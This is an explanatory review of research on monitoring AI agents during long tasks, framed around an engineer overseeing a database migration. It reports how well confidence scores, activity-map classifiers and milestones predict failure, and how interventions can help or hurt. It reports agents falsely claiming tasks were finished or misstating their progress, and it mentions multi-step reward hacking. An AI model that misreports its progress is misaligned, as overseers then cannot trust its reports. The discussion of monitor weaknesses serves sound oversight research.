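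The difference between an AUROC of 0.85 and one of 0.60 is large. Suppose a monitor is allowed to interrupt 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, and its risk scores follow bell curves of equal width for failed and successful runs. It would catch about 43% of the failing runs with an AUROC of 0.85, but only about 10% with 0.60.

The wording of the question does not seem to explain the weak early signal. In the main experiments, the models rated how likely the next search or page visit was to produce useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. Li and colleagues also tried two versions that asked for the probability of reaching the right final answer. Both gave the same pattern of a weak signal early and a strong one at the end, although only for one model on two of the benchmarks.

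### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, and its confidence fell from 70 to 65. Its confidence was 60 when it switched to headmasters with a Nobel-winning pupil, and 55 when it combined the clues. The combined search led to the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and the agent's confidence rose to 95. An overseer who stopped the run when confidence was lowest would have cut off the search that found him.

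The researchers counted switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The figures were 70% and 4.7 for the Chinese benchmark, and 37% and 1.3 for Humanity's Last Exam. When they checked 200 runs by hand, they found that the search had missed about a quarter of the switches, so the true numbers are probably higher.

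In the five steps before the last switch, the rank correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the last switch tends to come late in a run, when the agent has also gathered more evidence. An overseer also can't tell which switch is the last until the run is over.

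Switching is easy in these tasks because searching doesn't change the web. Commands on a computer change files, which makes it harder to start again. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the same phrases appeared in only half of the runs. Halfway through the runs, confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models Li and colleagues tested. The two kinds of task differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that early signals can be weakest where agents most easily recover from a bad start, and so where an overseer needs them least.

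### Retrying afterwards or intervening midway

Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using the agent's stated confidence. In one, the agent pauses to reflect and replan whenever its confidence drops below 80. In the other, it finishes, then starts again if its final confidence is below 90, up to a limit of ten attempts. Before each new attempt, it is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. Retrying after completion gave more correct answers for a similar total number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks.

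The quality of the alarms helps explain this. About 62% of all runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been right about 62% of the time. Halfway through, alarms at confidence below 80 were hardly better, at 68%. At the end, alarms at the same threshold were right 95% of the time and caught 46% of the failures. However, the experiment compared only one method of each kind, so another way of intervening midway might have done better.

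Waiting until the end of a run to check for failure is reasonable for research questions, because a wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it. The engineer can also wait when rehearsing on a copy of the database. On the real system, a check at the end would come too late, because the old database is gone after step 40.

### Three monitors that read runs early

Other researchers report more useful early signals. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each run to a sequence of activities, such as searching, editing and executing, and map which activities tend to follow which. A classifier then predicts failure from how often the agent visits each point on the map, how long its messages are, how many errors it encounters and how unusual its sequence is. On complete runs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.94 for the best dataset and about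 0.80 for SWE-agent, a coding agent. Halfway through SWE-agent's runs, the AUROC was already 0.72, which is 92% of its final value of 0.78.

Cho and colleagues also built a simple alarm from two rules, one of which looks for repeated cycles of activity. On average it went off about a third of the way through a SWE-agent run. It caught 95.5% of failing runs, and 86% of the runs it flagged failed. But 84% of all runs in that dataset failed, so flagging every run would have been nearly as precise. In 1,000 such runs, the rules would flag roughly 805 of about 843 failures and 132 of about 157 successes. Stopping every flagged run would therefore end most of the runs that would have succeeded.

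*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that is meant to make benchmarks cheaper to run. After each step, one classifier estimates the chance that the agent will succeed and another the chance that it will fail. If either estimate is high enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs, predicted 95% of those correctly and saved 26% of all steps. Across three benchmarks, it saved 13–26% of steps with 89–97% accuracy.

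The accuracy covers only the runs that EarlyEval stopped, so the classifiers could still be poor at predicting the rest. They were also trained on other agents' attempts at the same tasks. That is fair for scoring a new agent on an old benchmark, but an engineer with a new migration has no earlier attempts to train on.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small language model to predict failure from the task description and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, and partly on the share of required tests that the agent's code passed at each point. This monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. When they allowed it to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 31% of one model's failing runs and saved 20% of the tokens. Across the four models they tested, it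 saved 15–20%.

Only part of these savings comes from reading what the agent did. A control that used only the number of steps saved 11% of the tokens for the same model. When Wang and colleagues removed the recent steps from the monitor's input and left the task description, it still caught 23% of failing runs, compared with 31% when it had both. Much of the monitor's success therefore probably came from recognising difficult tasks and long runs.

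### Difficult tasks and bad runs

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) asked how much of such monitors' performance comes from recognising the task. Like the earlier example, theirs has an easy task and a hard one, but it uses real runs. An agent attempted two tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites, ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens in the runs gives every run of the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9.

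The table shows how many of the 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run this predictor orders correctly, with a tie again counting as half.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the hard task | the easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| the hard task | the hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| the easy task | the easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| the easy task | the hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

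The total is 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write the pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross.

w is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task, A_within is the AUROC for those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC for all other pairs. In the Django example, w = 18/100, A_within = 0.5 and A_cross = 81/82, which again gives 0.90.

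The share of pairs that compare runs of the same task is 18% with only two tasks and close to zero with hundreds. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, this share, w, was at most 0.00068. If a monitor on those datasets went from guessing to ranking runs perfectly within each task, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003. The engineer can therefore learn almost nothing from a pooled AUROC about whether a monitor can tell a bad run of her migration from a good one.

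In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) found the same problem in a different way. They took one run by each of seven models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed a task reached an AUROC of 0.92. Their own predictors, which used the first 20 steps of a run, reached about 0.63.

When different models ran the same task, the predictors scored about 0.61, while using only each model's overall failure rate scored 0.72. When the stronger of two models had failed and the weaker had succeeded, the predictors ranked the pair correctly only 42% of the time. So they had mostly learned to recognise which model was running. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for the task and the model, the first 20 steps did not measurably improve the predictions.

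The difference affects what an overseer should do after an alarm. If the task is too hard, she should stop or do it herself. If the model is too weak, she should switch to a stronger one. Retrying with the same agent is worthwhile only after a bad run. Suppose easy and hard tasks are equally common, and an agent solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. An alarm on every hard task catches 90% of all failures, but a retry after such an alarm succeeds only 10% of the time. The failures it misses are on easy tasks, where a retry would succeed 90% of the time.

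Bad runs are common enough for detecting them early to matter. Shi and Assunção studied repeated runs by two older models on 522 tasks. They attribute 53% of the variation in outcomes to the task and 42% to differences between runs of the same task by the same model.

### The signal within a single task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the within-task signal in several large collections of repeated runs. The table shows the results for 80,036 runs of SWE-agent with three Llama models. The predictor used only the first few turns of each run, where a turn corresponds to a step.

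| Turns seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Fewer than half of the runs lasted 20 turns, so the rows don't all describe the same runs. But the signal also grew in a fixed set of runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In a second collection, 67,074 runs by a stronger coding model, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67.

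They also retested two of the published monitors. They had to rebuild the activity-map classifier of Cho and colleagues from its description, and their version matched the published result on complete SWE-agent runs. After one turn, its within-task AUROC was 0.507. Before the agent had done anything, EarlyEval's pooled AUROC on the second collection was up to 0.72, although its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.50. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run. This doesn't invalidate EarlyEval's savings, because knowing that a task is hard is often enough to predict a benchmark score.

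The retest revealed another error, which comes from measuring progress as a fraction of a run's final length. Suppose successful runs last 20 steps and failing ones 80. The 25% point is then step 5 of a successful run and step 20 of a failing one, so a monitor could separate them perfectly by counting steps. At step 5 of a run in progress, the count is the same whether the run will succeed or fail. The rebuilt classifier's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% point and 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of input. The final length alone, which nobody knows during the run, gave 0.614.

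The retest did not include FailFast, Wang and colleagues' monitor. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues think its results fit their own, since it waits 20 steps and learns from test progress during the run. The wait is fixed, so an overseer can count the steps. But Wang and colleagues report how many failures FailFast catches across all tasks, so its within-task AUROC remains unknown.

The early signal was also weaker for better agents. Across 17 models working on everyday assistant tasks, the rank correlation between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC of its failures was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Among the Llama models, the AUROC after ten turns fell from 0.64 for the smallest to 0.57 for the largest. The models differ in more than capability, so this is only an association. If it holds, monitors that work on today's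 weaker agents may become less useful as agents improve.

### Correcting the halfway figure

Li and colleagues also compared runs on different questions and measured progress as a fraction of each run's final length, so both corrections could apply to their results.

The halfway AUROC of 0.60 includes any effect of question difficulty on the model's confidence. The AUROC for attempts at the same question is therefore probably lower, which would strengthen the finding that early confidence is a poor guide to failure. The final AUROC of 0.85 could fall further, because confidence that separated hard questions from easy ones could score well without separating failed attempts from successful ones at the same question.

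Li and colleagues provide a partial check for one model on BrowseComp. They divided the questions into three groups by how many of the eight attempts succeeded and calculated the AUROC of confidence within each group.

| Successful attempts out of eight | Just before the last switch | Five steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3–5 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 6–8 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Much of the late signal therefore remains, but the early signal nearly disappears. The groups are coarse, because the first still mixes questions the model never answered with questions it answered twice. With eight attempts at each question, an exact within-task comparison would be possible.

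The effect of measuring progress by final length is harder to guess. The latest confidence score doesn't count steps, so it leaks less about final length than the activity map does. The lowest score so far may leak more, because the minimum over 40 steps tends to be lower than the minimum over six. But at a fixed step, some runs would be about to finish and would already show their informative final confidence, so the AUROC at step 20 could be higher than at the halfway point. The 0.85 at the end doesn't have this problem, because an overseer can see when a run has finished.

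### When it pays to stop a run

Even an accurate alarm is useful only if acting on it improves the result. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to test whether stopping early would let an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget of tokens. They first had a program choose which tasks to attempt, based on how often another model had solved them and how many tokens they took. In one test with a budget of two million tokens, the agent solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn.

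Adding a monitor that could stop runs after five turns did not help. In simulations with monitors of varying accuracy, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. The real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns. In another collection, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

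Those thresholds apply to saving computation, where a failed run wastes only tokens, but for the engineer a failed migration may do far more damage. Suppose again that success gains the company 1 unit and failure loses it 4, and that 85% of runs succeed. Letting every run continue is worth an average of 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 per run. With an AUROC of 0.60, the bell-curve monitor described earlier stops 5% of good runs and 10% of bad ones. If stopping a run does no harm, the monitor avoids an average loss of 0.06 per run and gives up an average gain of about 0.04. So a weak monitor can be slightly worthwhile when failure is very damaging and stopping is safe.

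An overseer can also intervene without ending the run, but that can make results worse too. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic that predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted that a run would fail, the system undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions lowered one model's success rate from 64% to 38%, while another model's rate stayed at about 70%.

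Vasudev and colleagues explain such results with a simple formula. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot with simulated household chores, p was 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, and intervention helps only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. In a larger test, the best method raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. With the same r and d, an agent that failed only half the time would lose 22 points.

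Nearly all the harm on the question-answering tasks came from interventions at the first steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. For one model, the success rate was 57% with no interventions, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with interventions at random moments. The critic's high AUROC may partly reflect which questions were hard, since it too came from runs of different tasks. Better prediction would not have solved the whole problem, because success rose by only 4 to 8 percentage points when Vasudev and colleagues counted only interventions in runs that would have failed.

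Wang and colleagues' restart experiments show that what happens after an alarm can matter more than the alarm itself. They used a looser setting that stopped 388 of every 1,000 runs, of which about 228 would have failed and 160 would have succeeded.

| After the alarm | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net gain per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 46 | 44 | 2 |
| Start again with the old edits available | 66 | 14 | 52 |

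In the second version, the agent starts with a clean history but can inspect the code changes from the stopped run and keep or discard them. Success rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, and token use rose by 44%. Starting from nothing raised success only to 66.8%. The alarms were identical in both cases, so the value of a forecast depends heavily on how much good work the overseer's response preserves.

### Why an early signal can be weak

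A low AUROC early in a run has several possible causes, and most of them don't support the claim that step-by-step oversight needs a predictable environment.

The effects of a mistake may not appear in the environment until it is too late to repair them. The text setting at step 9 is an example if the engineer's tests contain no accents. If most failures were like this, she would have no grounds for refusing the harmful step, and the claim would be right about that environment.

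Alternatively, the signs may be there but the predictor may miss them. Li and colleagues had a second language model read half of each BrowseComp run and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. Some of that advantage may come from difficulty and length, because hard questions and long runs both produce more failed searches. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every signal has the same limits.

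So far, a model's internal activations early in a run have not reliably predicted whether the run will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear readouts on two coding models' activations during the first ten turns and found average within-task AUROCs of about 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. For one of the models, they could rule out a value above roughly 0.55. A more complicated readout might predict failure better.

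A third possibility is that the agent makes visible mistakes and then corrects them. Path switching is an example, and it may also help explain why stronger agents' failures are harder to predict. If a strong agent fixes every error its tests reveal, only errors the tests miss can cause failures. Early trouble then predicts failure poorly because the agent recovers well, which is the opposite of what the claim requires.

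The agent may also not have made its decisive mistake yet. An agent that goes wrong at step 30 may show no sign of it at step 10, but an overseer who judges every step can still catch the mistake at step 30. This may be common in coding benchmarks. The code the agent is repairing doesn't change by itself, so much of the variation between runs of the same task must come from the agent's own choices, and after five turns the agent still has many of those to make.

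A low AUROC alone can't distinguish some of these explanations, but researchers could separate them by copying two runs at step 10 and continuing each 20 times. If both succeed 12 times, they had the same chance of success at step 10, so there was no difference for a monitor to detect. If one succeeds 19 times and the other three, their chances differed, and a better monitor might learn to detect that.

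An overseer may still be able to rank an agent's next actions when the early part of the run barely predicts whether the agent will fail. In the 101-round match, she could rank them even though the first round barely predicted the winner.

### Predicting failure and looking for harm

All these monitors are automated, and nearly all predict whether an agent will complete a benchmark task. Human reviewers may notice different things, and they may be looking for something other than task failure, such as harm. An agent can fail a coding task by running out of steps without hurting anyone, or it can complete a data migration but expose customers' records along the way.

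Some harm, such as breaking the rule against deleting anything without a backup, is easier to recognise than failure. The closest result among these monitors comes from Cho and colleagues, whose classifier separated safe from unsafe runs with an AUROC of 0.89 on a safety benchmark. But it used complete runs, so any unsafe action had already taken effect.

Other harm is harder to recognise because the tests used to train the monitor don't detect it. If the test data contains no accented names, a monitor trained on thousands of such migrations will count the faulty text setting as part of a successful run.

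## Milestones, partial credit and finished tasks

Most of these monitors looked for signs of trouble in the agent's behavior. The engineer can also check what the agent has finished, for instance whether all the tables exist by step 12 and whether the row counts match by step 25. Such milestones are easy to check, but they help her forecast the outcome only if runs that reach them are more likely to succeed.

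AgentBoard, a 2024 benchmark for language-model agents, introduced the "progress rate", which tracks how much of a task an agent has completed as the run goes on. Many benchmarks now give partial credit for the share of a task's milestones or requirements that the agent meets.

### Four scores for the same migration

Suppose the engineer writes ten checks for the finished migration. Five cover the customer data: the tables exist, the row counts match, and the balances, email addresses and names are unchanged. The other five cover the switchover: the website reads from the new database, the billing program does too, staff can log in, pages load quickly, and the old database is gone. The names check fails because of the faulty text setting, and the other nine pass.

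| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of checks passed | 9/10 = 90% |
| A check also fails if one it depends on fails | 6/10 = 60% |
| In addition, a failed essential check sets its group to zero | (0 + 2/5)/2 = 20% |
| Every check must pass | 0% |

In the second row, the checks for switching over the website, switching over the billing program and deleting the old database also fail, because all three depend on the names being right. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule by arranging a task's requirements in a dependency graph. The third row follows the scoring in *INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026), which sorts requirements into groups and gives a group 0 if an essential item in it fails. If the names are essential, the data group scores 0 and the switchover group scores 2/5.

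The migration has plainly failed, but the simplest rule gives it 90%, including 10 percentage points for deleting the only good copy of the names. The stricter rules score it more accurately, but someone has to know in advance which items are essential and what depends on them. If the names check uses only names without accents, all ten checks pass and every rule gives 100%.

### How far partial credit and completion diverge

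*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on Apple computers. It includes 140 tasks that involve several applications, each with two to seven checkpoints. Creating a calendar and adding three events, for example, has four. Using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, GPT-5.4 completed 48.6% of these tasks and scored 64.1% with partial credit.

Partial credit can also separate models that complete the same share of tasks. Two versions of UI-TARS, a model trained to operate computers, each completed 1.4% of the tasks, but with partial credit one scored 12.9% and the other 8.9%. Some of that credit doesn't reflect progress, because some checkpoints only test whether the agent left existing files alone. Two other models that couldn't produce a usable command in one of the test set-ups still scored 4.9%.

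The gap is much wider in KNOWS, the benchmark that Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*. An agent must research a topic on the web and turn the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task has about 25 items to check. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7, passed 64.7% of the items but completed only 2.7% of the tasks. One of its slide decks passed 59% of the items, but its layout was so messy that the deck was unusable.

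Some of this gap arises because a task counts as complete only if every item is right. An agent that gets each of 25 items right 90% of the time, independently, would complete only 7% of tasks. Grading errors widen the gap. An expert agreed with the automatic graders on 82 of 100 sampled judgements, and a grader that wrongly failed just 3% of items would pass a perfect 25-item document only 47% of the time. The task writers produced documents that passed every item, so the tasks are possible.

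*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models work on technical tasks for up to three hours. In 30 of the tasks, the model sees how a scientific program behaves in six situations and has to write a program that behaves the same way in other situations. The average score on these 30 tasks was 22.1% under pass-or-fail grading and 65.3% with partial credit.

Partial credit is nearly the same on all three benchmarks, although completion rates range from 2.7% to 48.6%. The last column shows the failed runs' average credit, assuming every completed run earned full credit.

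| Benchmark | Completed | Partial credit | Partial credit in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAgentBench, GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 64.1% | 30% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 30 tasks | 22.1% | 65.3% | 55% |
| KNOWS, Comet | 2.7% | 64.7% | 64% |

A score of about 65% can therefore come from an agent that finishes half its tasks and gets little done on the rest, or from one that does most of each task but finishes almost none.

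Agents also complete a smaller share of tasks that span several applications. On WebArena-Pro, which has 300 tasks on 20 web applications, the two best agents each completed 62.3%. One of them, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol, completed 67.2% of tasks on a single site and 52.1% of those on two or more. Kerboua and colleagues take such drops as a sign that agents struggle to coordinate across applications. But the drop may reflect little more than the extra work, since an agent that completes 67.2% of single-site tasks would complete two independent tasks of that kind 45% of the time.

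### What the averages leave open

These gaps do not show whether early milestones predict completion. Suppose a task has four milestones, and 50 of 100 runs reach all four while the other 50 reach only two. Completion is 50% and partial credit is 75%, whichever two milestones the failed runs missed. If they all missed the first two, the engineer could identify every failure at the first milestone, which would have an AUROC of 1.0. If they all missed the last two, the first milestone would have an AUROC of 0.5.

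To tell them apart, researchers have to follow individual runs of the same task and compare how often runs finish when they have reached a milestone by a given step and when they have not. Li and colleagues tested each agent's work every 30 minutes, which would make this comparison possible.

Their timings show that a slow start is often a poor reason to stop a run. Of the runs that solved their task, 42% did so after the first hour. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 ranked ninth after one hour but finished fourth. Part of its delay came from slow responses, since it needed fewer steps than some faster models.

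### Why correct steps can fail to add up

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. The agent writes three small programs: one asks a person which restaurants they like, another finds a restaurant that suits everybody, and a third books a table. Each program is fine on its own. The agent should ask everyone and find a restaurant they all like before booking. But it could also book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and look for a common choice afterwards. If six guests each name three restaurants, it could make as many as eighteen bookings.

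They call the assumption that good parts will combine into a good whole "part-to-complete generalization" and present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing. An overseer who approved the three programs separately would miss the problem. If she approved each action as it happened, she could object at the second booking, as long as she remembered the first.

Many requirements constrain one another in this way. In one task Hao and colleagues describe, an agent planning a network of vehicle chargers correctly calculated that an electrical panel could supply another 53 kW, but then assigned it 88.5 kW because it had added in a different panel's spare capacity. In another task, an agent allocated 970 units of a part when only 770 were available. Each allocation might look reasonable to an overseer who didn't keep a running total.

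Later steps can also undo earlier ones. *OdysseyArena*, a benchmark by Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), includes a task in which an agent installs software packages until a project runs. Installing one package can remove another that conflicts with it, so a part of the project that worked at step 10 may be broken by step 20. Xu and colleagues give no credit for partial repairs, because fixing one part may make it harder to get the whole project to run.

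Omissions are even harder to notice. In one INTERLOCK task, an agent scheduled staff training but left out two of the six employees who were due for it. Its schedule matched its published record, and neither listed the two missing employees. The overseer would find the mistake only by comparing the schedule with the list of who needed training.

In some tasks, it is hard to say which steps are correct. In OdysseyArena's energy task, an agent runs a power grid for a set period, such as 120 days. Each day it decides how much power to draw from thermal, wind and solar plants and how to use a battery. Wind and solar output follow hidden cycles. The run ends early if the agent repeatedly fails to meet demand or overspends. To succeed, the agent must last the whole period and also meet overall limits on carbon intensity and grid stability.

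Emptying the battery on day 30 meets that day's demand but may cause a shortage on day 31. Burning more fuel may be fine if later days are clean enough. Surviving to day 60 is a kind of milestone, but the agent may already have used too much of its carbon allowance. Suppose the limit is an average of 50 units a day, with equal demand every day, and the first 60 days averaged 110. Even 60 more days with no emissions would leave the average at 55. An overseer who tracks the remaining allowance can therefore recognise some runs that are certain to fail, though she can't tell which of the others will succeed.

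### Training on completed tasks

Hao and colleagues developed INTERLOCK to generate practice tasks in which these connections matter. They start from a graph with three types of link. "Grounding" connects a decision to the evidence and rules behind it, "coupling" connects decisions that must satisfy a shared condition, and "realization" connects a decision to everything that has to change because of it. In the migration, the choice of text format should be based on customers' actual names (grounding), be consistent across the database, website and billing program (coupling), and be applied to every stored name (realization).

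AI agents turn each graph into a set of files, a request and a hidden list of requirements. The median task has 17 files and 30 requirements. Two Qwen models attempted each of 3,278 tasks five times, and a judging agent inspected the results, writing scripts to recalculate figures where necessary. Each model then trained on 8,957 of its own runs that the judge had marked as meeting every mandatory requirement. On AutomationBench, a separate set of office tasks, one model's success rate rose from 14.3% to 18.3% and the other's from 9.0% to 13.5%.

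This is outcome supervision despite the detailed requirements, because a run that meets 29 of its 30 mandatory requirements still counts as a failure. The results depended heavily on how carefully the outcome was checked. When the same judging model could read only a text summary of the files and could not run scripts, training on the runs it accepted left the first Qwen model at 13.2% on AutomationBench, slightly worse than before. With less access, the judge probably accepted more runs with hidden mistakes.

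Even a long list of requirements can miss something. One plan for the charging network met 41 of its 44 requirements but supplied only 462 of the 612 kWh needed. A payroll run passed all 29 of its requirements but withheld tax at 19.5% instead of 22% on certain payments. The researchers found this error in a separate check of the files. Hao and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such failures are.

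### Agents' reports of their own progress

The engineer could ask the agent how far it has got. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), agents helped simulated telephone customers and had to end every message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers worked out the correct label by replaying the conversation and checking the state of the customer's account and equipment.

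GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90% of the time before they acted and almost 90% of the time after they finished, but only 6–12% of the time midway through the work. Among the five models that did worst midway, 82–90% of the wrong labels were for an earlier stage, and the rest were for a completed task. One agent declared the job done after measuring a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200.

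Some newer models instead do worse once a task is finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74–100% of the time midway but 48–64% of the time after completion, when their mistakes always named an earlier stage. Such errors waste effort but do not leave a job unfinished. The pattern may not hold for other work, since Li and colleagues found that the fastest models on their three-hour tasks, including GPT-6 Astra, often claimed to have finished long before they had.

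A missing or wrong label also doesn't always mean that the agent has lost track of its work. In a more controlled test with scripted tasks, many midway failures occurred because the agent left out the report or went straight on to its next action. A correct "partly done" label can't be used to predict whether a run will succeed, because runs that later fail are also partly done at that stage.

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, had three small models shop in WebShop and estimate at each step what percentage of the task they had completed. On average, the estimates were at most 1.9 percentage points higher in successful runs than in failed ones. The researchers then trained the models with RePro, a method in which a model goes back over each finished run and estimates its progress again. These retrospective estimates differed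 between successful and failed runs by 6, 32 and 19 percentage points for the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively.

But the model makes the retrospective estimates after learning whether the run succeeded, and under its instructions the estimate for the last step of a successful run should be near 100%. Much of the separation could come from this knowledge. An overseer could not have used these estimates during the run, and they do not show that the difference was visible then.

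Asking an agent to estimate its progress can lower its success rate. In a pilot study with larger models, it reduced DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's rate from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one run, the agent treated a colour as already selected and estimated its progress at 80%. When given examples annotated in retrospect, it correctly described the colour on the same page as available but not selected, and estimated 45%. Such examples raised the two models' success rates to 59.6% and 47.3%. Examples with random percentages and invented reasons gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so only part of the improvement came from the annotations' content.

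The retrospective estimates were more useful for training. RePro raised average success in WebShop by 6 to 12 percentage points over similar training in which the agents also estimated their progress but received no reward based on hindsight. It rewards each step for the rise in estimated progress, so the total reward depends only on the first and last estimates, as with potential-based rewards. The estimates in between mainly determine which steps get the credit. Because that credit depends on how the run ended, RePro lacks MONA's protection against multi-step reward hacking.

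### Choosing and creating milestones

"The copied records match the originals" is a good milestone for the migration. Every successful run must reach it, later steps seldom undo it, and checking it can reveal a fault while the old database still exists. "The agent has chosen a text format" is a poor milestone because good and bad runs both reach it. Milestones are most useful when people can test each part of the work separately and finished parts stay finished, as in copying tables or adding events to a calendar. They are less useful for resolving package conflicts or running the power grid, where the value of a step depends heavily on the steps that follow.

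A designer can often create a better milestone by reordering the work. The agent could move a small group of customers through the new database, the website and a test invoice before it copies anyone else. The group has to be large enough, or chosen carefully enough, to include uncommon cases. If 2% of customers have accented names, a random sample of ten has an 18% chance of including one, while a sample of 200 has a 98% chance.

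Comparing complete copies takes less foresight than writing a test for each possible fault. If the engineer compares every field in the old and new databases, she'll find the damaged names even if she never thought about accents, along with any missing customers. Repeating the comparison after each later stage would show whether the agent has undone its own work.

Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how an agent may combine subtasks, to reduce mistakes in how the parts fit together. The restaurant agent, for instance, could have permission to make only one booking. They also advise against making subtasks too simple, since that moves the difficult decisions into the step of combining them, which nobody checks. An overseer who can't follow every detail could still judge a summary of the whole plan, though she then relies on the summary being accurate.

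The engineer can use practice runs to test whether a milestone predicts success. Suppose 20 of 40 runs reach it by step 25, and 18 of those succeed, compared with 6 of the other 20. Missing the milestone is then a useful warning. If instead 36 runs reach it and 27 of those succeed, along with 3 of the other 4, the success rate is 75% in both groups, so missing the milestone doesn't help predict failure. She may still want to check it if missing it would itself be harmful, for example if the milestone is having a working backup.

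## What human overseers can judge

The engineer would need dozens of practice runs to count how often a milestone predicts success, and she can't do that for every step. For most steps she relies on judgement from years of working with databases. How far that judgement can be trusted depends on the conditions in which she developed it.

### Stable cues and enough practice

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when people should trust an expert's intuition. They expected to disagree, because Klein had studied how well experienced professionals decide under pressure and Kahneman had shown how intuitive judgement fails, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to contain valid cues, observable signs with a stable connection to what is happening or about to happen. The person also needs enough practice, with good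 enough feedback, to learn those cues.

Fire commanders often meet both conditions. A burning building very probably shows signs before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Klein found that commanders rarely compared options. They thought of one plausible course of action, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviews about particular cases uncovered the cues they used, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

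Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, because large-scale history is too complex to forecast. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, in ways nobody can specify, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

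Cues can be valid without making single outcomes predictable. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because players can learn to recognise favourable bets, even though many of those bets lose. The match of 101 rounds is another such environment.

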